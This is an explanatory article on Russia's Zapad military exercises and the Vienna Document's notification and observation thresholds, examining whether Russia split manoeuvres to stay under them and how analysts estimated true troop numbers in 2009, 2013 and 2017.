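# Underreported Zapad exercises and the splitting of manoeuvres below Vienna Document thresholds

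## What must a state announce and open to observers when it holds a large exercise?

Zapad ("west" in Russian) is a military exercise that Russia holds with Belarus every four years. It rotates with Vostok (east), Tsentr (centre) and Kavkaz (Caucasus) as the strategic exercise that concludes the Russian army's training each year. Russia and Belarus declared just under 13,000 troops for each of the Zapad exercises of 2009, 2013 and 2017. Western governments and analysts put the true totals several times higher, and said that Russia had divided one operation into nominally separate exercises.

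The Vienna Document, an agreement among the 57 participating states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), requires a state that holds an exercise of 13,000 or more troops to invite all the others to send observers. Russia, Belarus and all NATO members belong to the OSCE. Because the rule depends on size, a state may try to avoid it by dividing a large exercise into smaller ones.

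### Why states announce exercises at all

An army on a large exercise does much of what it would do before an attack. It leaves its barracks, moves fuel and ammunition forward and sets up field headquarters. Neighbours can therefore mistake an offensive for an exercise, or mistake an exercise for an offensive and react to it. The OSCE's 2010 article *A new start for the Vienna Document* traces the rules to the first danger, saying that governments wanted to stop the two Cold War alliances from using their regular manoeuvres to launch surprise attacks. Ian Anthony's chapter *Confidence- and security-building measures in Europe*, in the 2015 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, emphasises the second.

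The fear of surprise had some basis. According to the CIA (1983), the Warsaw Pact's Soyuz exercises began in the late 1960s as classroom exercises for a few dozen staff officers, and the 1980 edition was the first for which planners intended to use troop units. The Soviet General Staff scheduled it to start on 9 December 1980 as cover for a 15-division intervention in Poland, where the Solidarity trade union was challenging the communist government, but the intervention did not take place. In a letter of 3 December 1980 about preparations for an allied exercise that month, the writer expected the organisers to announce it under the European rules of the time, but with less than the required 21 days' notice (University of Maryland Digital Archive, 1980). If both documents describe the same plan, as the dates suggest, the planners meant to give neighbouring states late but otherwise ordinary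 notice of an exercise intended to hide the intervention.

### From 25,000 troops to 9,000

The 21-day notice period came from the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which 35 states signed at the end of the conference that later became the OSCE. They promised to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), the promise covered Soviet territory only within 250 kilometres of its European borders. Inviting observers was optional, as was giving notice of smaller manoeuvres and major troop movements.

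The United States used that last category for its Reforger exercises, which brought American troops across the Atlantic to West Germany. Unredacted's *Tanks participating in the Reforger 83 "military movement"* (2014), a post on the National Security Archive's blog, describes the American practice of calling Reforger a "movement" and never a "maneuver". The author infers from the position Washington took in 1976 that it probably did not give notice of the 40,000-troop exercise of 1983, but had not yet obtained the cables for that year.

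Zapad-81 caused an open dispute. The Soviet Union announced the exercise on 14 August 1981, exactly 21 days before it began on 4 September, and so met the deadline. But NATO's *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (1981) recorded that Moscow had given no troop numbers or types of unit, and that Western diplomats had asked at the foreign and defence ministries without result. The British government, in an answer printed in Hansard (1982), cited Soviet press reports of roughly 100,000 troops and added that Moscow had invited no observers. The year before Zapad-81, NATO (1980) had complained of vague areas and unit descriptions in the notices for two manoeuvres in East Germany, but for those it could at least record totals of about 30,000 and 40,000 troops.

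In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the "inadequate notification" of Zapad-81 had violated the Soviet Union's political commitment under the Helsinki Final Act. The fact sheet at the Reagan Library (1984) uses "legal obligation" only for Soviet breaches of treaties, such as the one banning biological weapons. The Vienna Document, like the Final Act, is politically but not legally binding, and states did not have to ratify it. If a government ignores it, the other participants can protest but cannot take the matter to court as a breach of treaty.

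A new agreement, reached in Stockholm in September 1986, required the participating states to give 42 days' notice of any exercise of at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and to invite observers at 17,000 troops. The rules applied as far east as the Urals. They also covered troops arriving from outside Europe if 13,000 or more were coming to join a large exercise or to assemble, so states could no longer avoid announcing a transatlantic deployment on the scale of Reforger by calling it a "movement". According to the U.S. Department of State, the talks produced little serious work in their first eighteen months, and a substantial result looked possible only in late summer 1986, when Moscow signalled that it would accept inspections on its own soil.

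The first Vienna Document followed in 1990, and the participating states revised it in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. The OSCE explains that the 1992 revision lowered the thresholds for observation, partly because armies had shrunk and the Soviet army had broken up, and that the 1994 revision added criteria for both notice and observation. The current edition took effect on 1 December 2011, after what an OSCE news story, *Vienna Document 2011*, called an 11-year deadlock. The 13,000-troop level at which the Stockholm rules required a state to give notice became the level at which the Vienna Document requires it to admit observers.

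| | Helsinki 1975 | Stockholm 1986 | Vienna 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice due at | more than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 guns |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Observers due at | optional | 17,000 troops | 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 guns |
| Landings and parachute assaults (notice / observers) | no separate level | 3,000 / 5,000 troops | 3,000 / 3,500 troops |
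| Inspections a state must accept | none | three a year | three a year |

### The notification threshold

Most arguments about Zapad concern a few numbered paragraphs of the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* (2011). Paragraph 40.1 sets the notification thresholds. A state must notify all other participating states in writing at least 42 days before an exercise of its land forces that involves at least 9,000 troops, 250 battle tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles, or 250 artillery pieces, mortars and multiple rocket launchers of 100 millimetres calibre and above. Reaching any one of these four figures triggers the requirement, and support troops count towards the 9,000. For an amphibious landing, a helicopter landing or a parachute assault, the threshold is 3,000 troops.

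Three phrases in the Vienna Document determine what a state must count together. The thresholds apply to activities that states conduct as a "single activity". The forces must take part in the same exercise under a "single operational command". The state must give notice if the exercise reaches a threshold "at any time" while it lasts. All three phrases were already in the 1986 Stockholm Document. Whether Russia broke the rules by dividing its exercises depends on how one reads these phrases.

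The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023), a fact sheet by an American research and advocacy group, points out that the Vienna Document mainly covers ground forces. Warships and aircraft do not by themselves bring an exercise under the rules. When a notifiable land exercise includes 200 or more sorties by fixed-wing aircraft, the state must add the air activity to its notice, but this does not add air force personnel to the troop count. If an outside analyst includes sailors and airmen, the analyst's total can therefore differ greatly from the government's even though both counted correctly.

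Under paragraph 39, the state whose territory hosts the exercise must give notice, even if none of its own soldiers take part. A visiting state must also give notice if its own share reaches the threshold. For Zapad, Belarus must give notice of activity on its soil, including that of Russian units, but this does not release Russia from its own duty to notify.

A state must give fairly detailed notice of a large exercise. Under the form that states agreed in Stockholm, it must give the purpose of the exercise, the level of command that organises and directs it, the troops each country is sending, the tanks and guns, the dates of each phase and the area by map coordinates. It must also give the "relationship of the activity to other notifiable activities", so a state that announces two linked exercises must declare the link. It does not have to declare links to exercises below the threshold,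 because it does not have to announce those at all.

Participating states also circulate a calendar by 15 November each year of the notifiable exercises they plan for the following year. In 2012 they agreed to encourage voluntary notice of their most significant exercises below the thresholds, according to the Arms Control Association. Separately, they exchange information each year on the organisation, manpower and major weapons of their forces.

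These duties apply only inside the zone of application, which consists of Europe as far as the Urals, the adjoining sea and air space, and the Central Asian participating states. The zone includes Belarus, the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad and western Russia, but not Siberia or the Russian Far East, where much of a Vostok exercise takes place. That part of the exercise is exempt from the rules whatever its size.

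### What observers may see

A state must invite observers when an exercise reaches 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 guns, or 3,500 troops for landings and parachute assaults (paragraph 47.4). The figures for armoured vehicles and guns are the same as those for notification, so an exercise with 500 armoured combat vehicles needs both a notice and observers, however few soldiers take part. Modern brigades have a lot of equipment for their numbers, so an exercise with just under 13,000 troops may still require observers.

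Paragraphs 50 to 57 govern the visit, and much of their content comes from the Stockholm text. Each participating state may send two observers. The host gives them a map, briefs them at the start on the purpose and phases of the exercise, and updates them daily on its progress. They must be able to watch the major combat units directly. Whenever possible, they should also visit some units and talk to commanders and soldiers. Under the Stockholm text, the visit lasts from when the exercise reaches the observation threshold until it falls below that threshold for the last time.

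Observation is meant to let foreign officers confirm that the exercise is "non-threatening in character" and matches its notice. The host draws up the programme, supplies the transport and guides the party, and it may keep the officers away from restricted sites. They could hardly count every battalion in a force spread over two countries. But they could see that a headquarters was directing units missing from the notice, or that a unit in the field was much larger than declared. A government hiding such discrepancies would have to plan the programme to keep observers from seeing them.

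### Exercises without warning

Paragraph 41 exempts snap exercises, which are held without advance notice to the troops, from the 42-day rule. An army cannot test its readiness if its soldiers know about the exercise six weeks ahead. The state must still notify the other states when the troops start to move. Under paragraph 58, it need not invite observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours. The exemption depends on what the troops knew, so a general staff can claim it even for an exercise it has been planning for months.

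Russia began to use snap exercises heavily in 2013. Anthony counts six large ones that year, including the biggest in two decades in February, and five more in 2014. Russian officials described them as tests of the military reforms that followed 2008, which were meant to produce smaller forces able to react faster. That explanation is plausible for most of them, but the exercise of February 2014 appears, according to the account that Anthony cites, to have put in place forces that later took part in the seizure of Crimea, and to have screened the movement of special forces and airborne troops into the peninsula. So an exercise served as cover for an attack, which the rules had been meant to prevent since 1975, and it was a snap exercise, the one category for which other states get no warning.

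### Ceilings on very large exercises

The Vienna Document limits the size and number of exercises, even when they are announced. Under paragraphs 67 to 70, a state may hold only one exercise of more than 40,000 troops, 900 tanks, 2,000 armoured combat vehicles or 900 guns within three calendar years. It may hold six a year with between 13,000 and 40,000 troops, of which no more than three may exceed 25,000, and it may not run more than three exercises above 13,000 at the same time. It must notify the other states of any exercise above 40,000 troops by 15 November two calendar years before it takes place, which gives them more than a year's warning.

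The Stockholm rules had been looser. They allowed exercises of more than 40,000 troops if the state had listed them in its calendar for the year, and exercises of more than 75,000 with about two years' notice. Neither rule limited how many such exercises a state could hold.

The present ceiling gives Russia a second reason to declare a low figure, besides not having to host foreign observers for a week. A Zapad declared at 70,000 troops would use up Russia's allowance for three calendar years, and a Kavkaz exercise of similar size within that period would break the ceiling. This incentive does not show what Russian planners had in mind.

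### Asking questions and sending inspectors

A state that doubts its neighbour's account can also ask, under paragraph 16, for an explanation of any unusual and militarily significant activity, and the neighbour must reply within 48 hours. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the state can call for a meeting, first with the neighbour and then with all participating states. According to the Arms Control Association, numerous governments tried this in April and again in December 2021, as Russian forces gathered near Ukraine before the full-scale invasion of February 2022.

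Paragraphs 74 to 91 also let any participating state inspect an area where it believes a notifiable exercise is under way, whether or not the host has announced one. This right is more useful for a divided exercise because, unlike an invitation to observe, an inspection does not depend on the host's own count. The host cannot refuse because it considers the suspicion baseless. Under the Stockholm text, a dispute over the reasons may not delay the team, which can enter the country within 36 hours of the request.

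Inspections are tightly limited, though. A team has at most four inspectors and 48 hours in the area. They may split into two pairs and may work from the ground, the air or both, but some military sites stay closed to them. No state has to accept more than three inspections in a calendar year, or more than one from the same country. These quotas cover all of a state's territory within the zone, so Russia west of the Urals has the same limit of three inspections as Luxembourg.

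The inspection quota often ran out early. The OSCE described in 2010 a "usual run on inspections at the beginning of the year", after which nobody could inspect anything for the remaining months. Zapad takes place in September, so other governments would have had to hold back in the spring to keep an inspection available for it. A country that had already used its own turn could only ask another to inspect. Since 2020 the quota has mattered little. The Arms Control Association noted in February 2023 that numerous states had stopped hosting inspections in person, citing the pandemic, while the electronic exchange of data continued.

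## How large were Zapad 2009 and Zapad 2013?

Zapad-2009 ran from 8 to 29 September 2009, mainly on training grounds in Belarus. The Jamestown Foundation's *Zapad 2009 Rehearses Countering a NATO Attack on Belarus* (2009) gives the declared figure as 12,500 troops, 6,000 of them Russian. Charter 97 (2009), a Belarusian opposition news site, put the Belarusian share at 6,500, but dated the start of the exercise to 18 September. A table that NATO published in its magazine *NATO Review* after the 2017 exercise gives the announced figure as 11,900, without explaining the difference. Both totals are below the observation threshold of 13,000.

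Accounts of the equipment differ far more. The first Jamestown article counted 40 aircraft among 200 items of hardware. The Jamestown Foundation's *Ten Years of Anti-NATO Exercises by Russian and Belarusian Armed Forces* (2009) took its numbers from *Krasnaya Zvezda*, the Russian army's newspaper, and reported more than 100 aircraft and 4,000 pieces of equipment for the same 12,500 or so troops. Neither total separates tanks, guns and armoured vehicles, which have their own thresholds, from lorries and trailers, so these figures are not enough to determine whether Russia and Belarus had to invite observers.

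### Three exercises called Autumn

Russia held at least one other large exercise in its west that summer besides Zapad. WPS's *Maneuvers 1,500 by 300 Clicks Wide* (2009), an English digest of the Russian press, described a single exercise called Autumn 2009 (Osen-2009) that was "taking place practically all over Russia". After a first phase in the Caucasus, it continued in the north-west in August under the code name Ladoga-2009, over an area 1,500 kilometres wide and 300 deep.

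RIA Novosti (2009), the Russian state news agency, presented the same events that month as separate exercises. Kavkaz-2009, held in the Caucasus from 29 June to 10 July, had involved every brigade stationed in that military district, together with Russia's naval forces on the Black Sea and the Caspian. Ladoga-2009 was under way, led by General Vladimir Boldyrev, commander of the Ground Forces. Zapad would follow in September, when Russia would send "two full-sized armies" to Belarus. An army normally has several brigades, so 6,000 Russians could have been only a fraction of one army. Presumably the armies sent their headquarters and some of their units.

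Foreign observers mostly treated Ladoga and Zapad as one event. The Estonian analyst Kaarel Kaas discussed them together while they were still running. In *Words and Steel* (2009), he disputed Moscow's claim that they were meant to practise counter-terrorism, judging the forces too large and the exercises too high a priority for that. The two exercises also seem to have shared a scenario, which The Economist described in *War Games* (2009). In it, ethnic Poles rose up in western Belarus and "terrorists" from Lithuania attacked Kaliningrad. Three brigades resembling NATO's then invaded western Russia, where an air assault division from Pskov and a motorised rifle brigade drove them back. The uprising fits Zapad's ranges in Belarus, and the battle around Pskov fits Ladoga's area in the north-west. A shared scenario is some evidence of common planning, though two headquarters can work from the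 same one.

### What NATO counted in 2009

NATO's International Military Staff gave the allies' ambassadors a secret briefing on Ladoga and Zapad on 18 November 2009. The staff counted 15,000 Russian troops in Ladoga, which it dated from 10 August to 29 September, and 18,000 troops in Zapad, of whom 11,000 were Russian and 7,000 Belarusian. These figures come from the American mission's cable to Washington about the briefing, which WikiLeaks released in February 2011. The New Zealand news site Scoop has the full text in *Cablegate* (2009).

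That makes 33,000 troops for the two exercises. They overlapped for three weeks, so all these troops could have been in the field at once. The Swedish Defence Research Agency estimated about 28,000 for all three exercises in the series. Its total includes Kavkaz, which ended two months before Zapad began, so these troops never all exercised together. The total is also 5,000 lower than the NATO staff's figure for just two of the exercises, which shows how uncertain these numbers are.

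On the day of the secret briefing, NATO's spokesman, James Appathurai, gave the press a much lower figure. He believed that "Autumn 09" was the Russian name for the Russian and Belarusian exercises, and he said that "if you put the total number of forces together, it was 13,000" (NATO (2009)). As far as he knew, he said, this was the biggest Russian exercise since the end of the Cold War. He did not explain why his total for all the exercises was 5,000 below the staff's figure for Zapad alone. He may have been using the declared figures, or he may have rounded up the 12,500 for Zapad and given it as the total.

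The *NATO Review* table also gives 13,000 for Zapad-2009, but it may repeat what Appathurai told the press. If that estimate is right, the declared figure was about 1,000 too low, which hardly amounts to concealment, and Russia hid something in 2009 only if Ladoga and Zapad were really one exercise. With the secret figure of 18,000, Zapad would have required observers even without Ladoga.

The military staff did not draw that conclusion. It said that the Russians had run the scenario as a series of exercises, "possibly" to keep the number of troops below the level that requires observers, and it judged that the exercises had shared a command centre. But splitting off Ladoga would not have kept Zapad below that level if Zapad alone was 5,000 troops over it. The staff may have included sailors and airmen, whom the rules exclude, or counted troops in Russia and Belarus together, where the two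 governments counted them separately. Its figure exceeds the declared one by 5,500 troops, some 5,000 of them Russian, but the cable does not list units. The cable also records that Germany's experts had found no formal violation.

Russia's ambassador to NATO, Dmitry Rogozin, spoke about the exercises in the NATO-Russia Council on 25 November but gave no details of their size, according to a second cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009). He said Russia had invited international observers although it was not legally required to, whereas Appathurai had told reporters a week earlier that it had invited none.

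When the first cable became public, the press focused mainly on its poor assessment of the Russian army. The Moscow Times' *Leaks See NATO Not Impressed by Military* (2011) and CBS News' *WikiLeaks* both quoted its findings on ageing equipment and a shortage of manpower, and CBS News left out the troop numbers. The shortage can affect the count, because units that lack soldiers are smaller in the field than on paper. An analyst who recognises a brigade and assumes it is at full strength will overestimate the total.

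### The declared figure in 2013

The next Zapad, in 2013, was larger, and public sources contain much more information about it. Its active phase lasted from 20 to 26 September, on six ranges in Belarus and two in Kaliningrad, and the two presidents again attended the end. The best account of the numbers is a chapter by two Swedish analysts, Jörgen Elfving and Peter Mattsson, who worked from Russian and Belarusian news reports and official statements. It appeared in *Russia's Zapad 2013 Military Exercise* (2015), edited by Zdanavičius and Czekaj for the Jamestown Foundation and the National Defence Academy of Latvia.

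The usual declared figure for Zapad 2013, the 11,920 in the *NATO Review* table, probably counts the Russian troops in both Russia and Belarus but leaves out the Belarusians. Some of the sources that Elfving and Mattsson consulted had 9,400 Russians exercising in Russia and about 2,500 in Belarus. The official figure for the Russians in Belarus was 2,520, which brings the total to exactly 11,920.

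The official figures for the troops in Belarus were 10,400 Belarusians and the same 2,520 Russians, for a total of 12,920, just below the 13,000 threshold. Soldiers from Armenia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, which belong with Russia and Belarus to a military alliance called the Collective Security Treaty Organization, also came for Cooperation 2013, a drill held in the Mogilev region of Belarus from 19 to 25 September. Sources put their number at 300 to more than 600, and even the lower figure brings the official count above 13,000. Elfving and Mattsson could not establish exactly how the drill was integrated with Zapad, but they assessed that the two scenarios were related and included its troops in their total.

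Adding the troops on Russian soil brings the figure to about 22,000, with 13,000 in Belarus and more than 9,500 in Russia. OSW's *West 2013* (2013), an analysis by a Warsaw institute, gave more than 22,000 soldiers for Belarus, Kaliningrad and the Baltic Sea, and it is dated 25 September, a day before the exercise ended. The figure of 11,920 is therefore too low a baseline for comparison with outside estimates, because nearly twice as many troops were openly taking part under the Zapad name.

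The wider count includes more equipment as well as more troops, with 530 armoured vehicles compared with 350 in the official information. About 70 of the 350 were tanks, which the Vienna Document counts separately, so the 530 included at most about 460 armoured combat vehicles, below the threshold of 500.

Russia was more open about Zapad 2013 than it had been in 2009. It described the exercise to the NATO-Russia Council on 24 July and to the OSCE on 8 August, 43 days before the active phase and one day earlier than the rules require. It also invited foreign military attachés in Moscow, and about 60 accepted.

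### Which forces make up the difference

Estimates above 22,000 include drills that Russia held at the same time under other headings. Elfving and Mattsson listed each drill, with a troop number where they could find one.

| Force | Troops | Connection with Zapad 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Troops in Belarus | about 13,000 | part of it by name |
| Troops in Kaliningrad and elsewhere in Russia | about 9,500 | part of it by name |
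| Interior troops, from 17 September | 20,000 | the interior ministry used the name "Zapad 2013" |
| Northern Fleet in the Barents and Kara seas, 21–25 September | about 2,500 | separate exercise, overlapping dates |
| Strategic Missile Forces at Teykovo, 23–28 September | over 1,500 | separate staff exercise, overlapping dates |
| Kamenka range, 20–26 September | 700 | members of the brigade said they were in Zapad |
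| Strugi Krasnye range, same week | over 500 | similar drill, same dates |
| Luga range, an air defence exercise, a paratroop battalion | no figure | varies |

These numbers add up to about 47,000. Karlis Neretnieks, a retired Swedish major general, reached nearly the same total in a commentary on the exercise. He wrote that the number of participants started at about 12,000 and later rose to some 45,000, including 20,000 interior troops, and that 2,500 sailors on 30 ships of the Northern Fleet should be added. He did not name his sources, which may well have been the same Russian announcements, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks.

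The interior troops are by far the largest addition. They belonged to the interior ministry, not the army, and Neretnieks explains that in wartime they protect mobilisation and hunt down irregular units. During this drill they practised freeing hostages, fighting terrorists and guarding important sites, including installations of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. The evidence linking the drill to Zapad is good. In the headline of its press release of 17 September, the interior ministry called the drill special exercises "Zapad 2013". The day before, President Putin had told a video conference that interior troops and civilian ministries would carry out extensive inspections alongside the army's preparations, and had ordered a group in the defence ministry to work with the civilian authorities taking part.

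It is less clear how far the 20,000 belong in a count for the Vienna Document, because its thresholds concern land forces under a single operational command and these men answered to another ministry. Elfving and Mattsson could follow their drill only until about 22 September, the third day of Zapad's active phase, though it may have gone on longer. Without the 20,000, the total falls from 47,000 to about 27,000.

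The Northern Fleet's part is easier to judge. The figure of 2,500 men comes from detailed reports, which also mention up to 30 vessels and 20 aircraft. OSW also treated Zapad as one part of a larger series that included the Barents Sea. However, most of these men were probably sailors, whom the troop threshold does not cover. The 2,500 included about 300 paratroopers, who landed by helicopter on the Sredny peninsula to reinforce the coastal defence.

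There is no troop number for the air force, only a count of 60 to 90 aircraft and helicopters, which flew from bases as far away as Voronezh. Another 10 ships of the Baltic Fleet took part in Zapad proper, and the 22,000 may or may not include their crews.

Russia also called up reservists, for the first time in 25 years according to the Russian media. The defence ministry reported 1,500 in the Leningrad region, while other reports gave at least 2,000. The army assigned many of them to the brigade that exercised at Kamenka and to artillery units at Luga, and another 700 reservists served with the Russian units in Belarus. The other rows probably include some of these men already, so adding all the reservists to the 47,000 would probably count some of them twice.

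The Moscow newspaper *Moskovsky Komsomolets* wrote during the exercise that about 10,000 Russian soldiers were training in parallel and that their activity had nothing to do with Zapad's central idea. Even Elfving and Mattsson found no clear tie between Zapad and the paratroop battalion training in the Tula and Ryazan regions, though they did not rule one out. They linked most of the other drills to Zapad because the scenarios were similar and the dates were the same. The Russian army normally finishes its training year in September, so some drills would have fallen in the same week anyway.

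### The estimates of 70,000 and 90,000

Stephen Blank, an American specialist on the Russian military, published the best-known estimate eight days after the exercise ended. In *What Do the Zapad 2013 Exercises Reveal?* (2013), he argued that the drills stretched from the Arctic to Voronezh and tested every branch of the armed forces, along with interior troops, logistics, engineers and medical staff, which Russia could not have done with 10,000 men. He put the true figure at "closer to 70,000", based on unofficial Western estimates given off the record.

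Blank's argument supports a total above 10,000, which the public figure of 22,000 already shows, but it does not support 70,000. An army can involve every branch and still send only a small part of each. Elfving and Mattsson concluded that most units on their list had sent a battalion or so, and two Belarusian mobile brigades had each sent 200 men. Blank also cited the drill with the Central Asian allies as evidence of how far the operations reached, placing it in Central Asia. Elfving and Mattsson placed it in Belarus and had already counted its troops. The 70,000 figure could still be right, since Blank's informants may have had satellite images or intercepted signals that they could not discuss, but outsiders cannot check a total without a breakdown.

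The same 70,000 appears elsewhere. Elfving and Mattsson found it in the Swedish press in March 2014 but did not adopt it, and Neretnieks mentioned that "some sources" came close to it. These look more like one estimate being repeated than several independent ones. The collection by Zdanavičius and Czekaj could be cited for four quite different sizes, including the foreword's total of more than 75,000 Russians and Belarusians, which has no breakdown. Its key findings put the real number at no less than three times the official 12,500, which would be at least 37,500.

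*NATO Review*'s 90,000 is the highest of the estimates, and it also has no published derivation. It is nearly twice the total for the drills that Elfving and Mattsson could quantify. The drills without figures are unlikely to account for the other 43,000 or so troops, since they involved rocket and missile units at Luga, five aviation bases with some air defence units, and one battalion of paratroopers. Blank mentions Russian exercises with Mongolia at about the same time and a Pacific Fleet exercise just afterwards, and NATO may have included activity of that kind across the country. If so, the 90,000 would be the number of Russian soldiers training that September, most of them far from Belarus and some outside the zone of application.

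The table's first row, for Kavkaz-2008, is another reason for caution. NATO compared the 8,000 troops that Russia announced for that exercise with an estimate of 40,000. According to the accompanying article, about 40,000 troops began operations in Georgia on 7 August 2008, five days after the exercise ended. The column for estimated participants therefore seems to give the size of an invasion force in that row, and the article does not explain who is counted in the 90,000 for 2013.

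## How did analysts estimate the size of Zapad 2017, and how close did they come?

Zapad-2017 ran from 14 to 20 September 2017. A few days before it began, Igor Sutyagin, a specialist on the Russian military at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, published a forecast of its size, showing his calculations. About two weeks after it ended, he published a list of the units he had identified. Readers can therefore check his method against the result, but they cannot do this for the estimates of 70,000 and 90,000 troops in 2013.

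The declared figure was 12,700 troops. *The Zapad-2017 exercises* (2017), published by the Warsaw institute OSW ten days before the start, gives the Russian foreign ministry's breakdown of 7,200 Belarusians and 5,500 Russians, about 3,000 of whom would go to Belarus. That makes 10,200 troops in Belarus and 2,500 in Russia. Sources disagree about the number of Russians in Belarus. NATO gave 2,000, but the chief of the Belarusian general staff said about 3,000, according to BelTA's *Some 10,200 military personnel to participate in Zapad 2017 in Belarus* (2017). On the penultimate day, a Belarusian general told a briefing that 10,175 troops were exercising in the country, about 3,100 of them Russian, according to Giles's *Russia Hit Multiple Targets with Zapad-2017* (2018).

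The two governments also declared 680 armoured vehicles, including 250 tanks, and 200 guns, mortars and rocket launchers. Belarus expected 370 of the armoured vehicles, about 140 of them tanks, and up to 150 guns on its ranges. That leaves 310 armoured vehicles, including 110 tanks, and about 50 guns for the ranges in Russia.

### What governments forecast

Poland's General Staff put the Russian force at around 100,000, while Lithuania expected 140,000 troops and Ukraine 240,000. Sutyagin collected these figures in RUSI's *Zapad-2017* (2017). Ukraine's figure came from its National Security and Defence Council, which also predicted more than 10,000 heavy weapons. OSW considered the estimate an attempt to win Western, particularly American, support for Ukraine's defence.

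The standard figure became 100,000, which Germany's defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, and NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, both used before the exercise. Keir Giles, a British specialist on Russia, found no visible evidence for it. The figure may have come from von der Leyen's briefings. According to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Zapad 2017* (2017), these probably mentioned 100,000 as the upper limit, and she quoted it without the more conservative estimates.

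In *Zapad 2017* (2017), an interview for the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, the American analyst Michael Kofman said the numbers in circulation had little factual basis. He mentioned others' estimate of 70,000 to 75,000 for Zapad 2013. Anyone who scaled up from that figure was relying on a total without a breakdown.

Forecasters had one recent reason to expect a six-figure number. Russia had declared 12,500 troops for Kavkaz-2016, and its defence ministry announced afterwards that 120,000 had taken part at various stages across the country, according to Norberg and Simpson's *Zapad 2021 and Russia's Potential for Warfighting* (2021). That number covers several stages, so it is unclear how many troops were in the field at once.

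### From tanks to regiments

Sutyagin began with the declared heavy weapons. Tank regiments and artillery battalions have standard numbers of weapons and soldiers, so an analyst can look for a combination of units that would account for the declared weapons, then add up their soldiers. This method is called order-of-battle reckoning, after the military term for a list of the units taking part.

For Belarus he chose a Belarusian motorised rifle brigade of 4,900 men, a Russian tank brigade of 2,900, an artillery battalion of about 200 and some 2,000 support troops. For the Russian ranges he chose three units of the 2nd Guards Tamanskaya Division: a tank regiment of 1,950 men, a motorised rifle regiment of 2,525 and a reconnaissance battalion of 236.

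| | Tanks | Other armoured vehicles | Guns | Troops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared for Belarus | 140 | 230 | 150 | 10,200 |
| Sutyagin's units for Belarus | 134 | 241 | 140 | about 10,000 |
| Declared for Russia | 110 | 200 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Sutyagin's units for Russia | 125 | 201 | 52 | about 4,700 |

The weapons and troops declared for Belarus both matched the units involved. In Russia, the declared weapons roughly matched the units that own them, but those units have almost twice as many soldiers as Russia had declared. Sutyagin therefore raised the number of troops in Russia from the declared 2,500 to 4,700, which increased the total from 12,700 to 14,900 and put it above the observation threshold of 13,000.

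Later information supports Sutyagin's estimate for Belarus. At the briefing near the end of the exercise, the Belarusian general counted 138 tanks, 98 of them Russian, which leaves 40 Belarusian. Sutyagin had expected 94 Russian tanks and a Belarusian brigade with 40.

The Russian half also depends on the assumption that a regiment which sends its tanks sends all its men. Sutyagin's later list, RUSI's *Formations and Units involved in 'Zapad-2017' Russian-Belarussian strategic exercises* (2017), places both Tamanskaya regiments at the Luga range, south of St Petersburg, but with one battalion each, of 550 and 530 men. Sutyagin had named the right regiments but counted four times too many of their soldiers. The declared 2,500 was still much too low, because the list also places many units at Luga that he had not foreseen.

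### 4,162 railway wagons

In November 2016 Russia's defence ministry published its order for railway wagons to carry military loads in 2017, including 4,162 for Belarus. Deutsche Welle's *Moscow flexes its muscles* (2016) gave the number as 4,126, which is 83 times the 2016 figure.

Sutyagin used the wagon order to estimate how many more Russian troops could travel to Belarus. Russia's permanent facilities there had needed 125 wagons in 2015 and 50 in 2016, so about 4,000 were available for exercises. Support troops had already used some 250, and Russia's 6th Tank Brigade would need 734. He had evidence that the whole 4th Guards Kantemirovskaya Tank Division, with about 9,600 men, was also on its way, which would take 2,180 wagons one way. That left about 850, enough for 1,500 to 5,000 more troops depending on how much equipment they brought. The division and these additional troops added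 between 11,100 and 14,600 Russians to the 14,900 he had already counted.

The budget works only if 4,162 wagons travelled to Belarus and back. Sutyagin noted that the ministry had called them all return services, and evidently took this to mean round trips. It could also mean 4,162 one-way journeys, half in each direction. The ministry itself had described the movements that way in February 2017, when it told the newspaper *Novaya Gazeta* that it would use about 2,000 wagons to reach the exercise area and 2,000 to return, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Rekindled Train Wagon Debate Calls Into Question Planned Size for 'Zapad 2017'* (2017).

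If the figure counts both outbound and return journeys, only 2,081 wagons went to Belarus in the eleven months that the order covered. The Kantemirovskaya Division needs 2,180, so the whole division could not have travelled under this order even if Russia had sent nothing else to Belarus in that time.

The Russian Defense Policy blog post *"Training" for Zapad-2017* (2017) summarises an article in which Pavel Kovalev worked out how many of 2,081 wagons were left for Zapad itself. At the normal 57 wagons per military train, the wagons make up about 36 trains. He subtracted 11 trains used for earlier exercises by paratroopers, electronic warfare troops, engineers and signallers, one for the Russian facilities and two for traffic after Zapad. That left 22 trains, or 1,254 wagons, almost the same as the 1,250 he gave for Zapad 2013, when about 2,500 Russians went to Belarus.

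Sutyagin's own figures for the tank brigade and the tank division imply roughly four men per wagon. At that rate, 1,254 wagons would have brought 5,000 to 5,500 Russians. He had forecast 14,000 to 17,500. The corrected figure rules out a whole division in addition to the tank brigade, but it does not prove the official total of 3,100, since the wagons had room for 2,000 more men and infantry need fewer wagons per man than tank crews do.

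Eurasia Daily Monitor halved the order but still overestimated the force, concluding that the wagons could deliver two divisions with 30,000 men or more. It allowed one or two trains of at least 30 wagons for each battalion, whereas Kovalev estimated 80 to 110 wagons for the battalion itself and another train for its supplies and support. The Monitor also assigned the whole year's wagons to Zapad. The ministry was partly to blame for this second error, because its February statement linked the entire order to Zapad. According to OSW, Russia did not explain until August that the figure covered all joint exercises in 2017.

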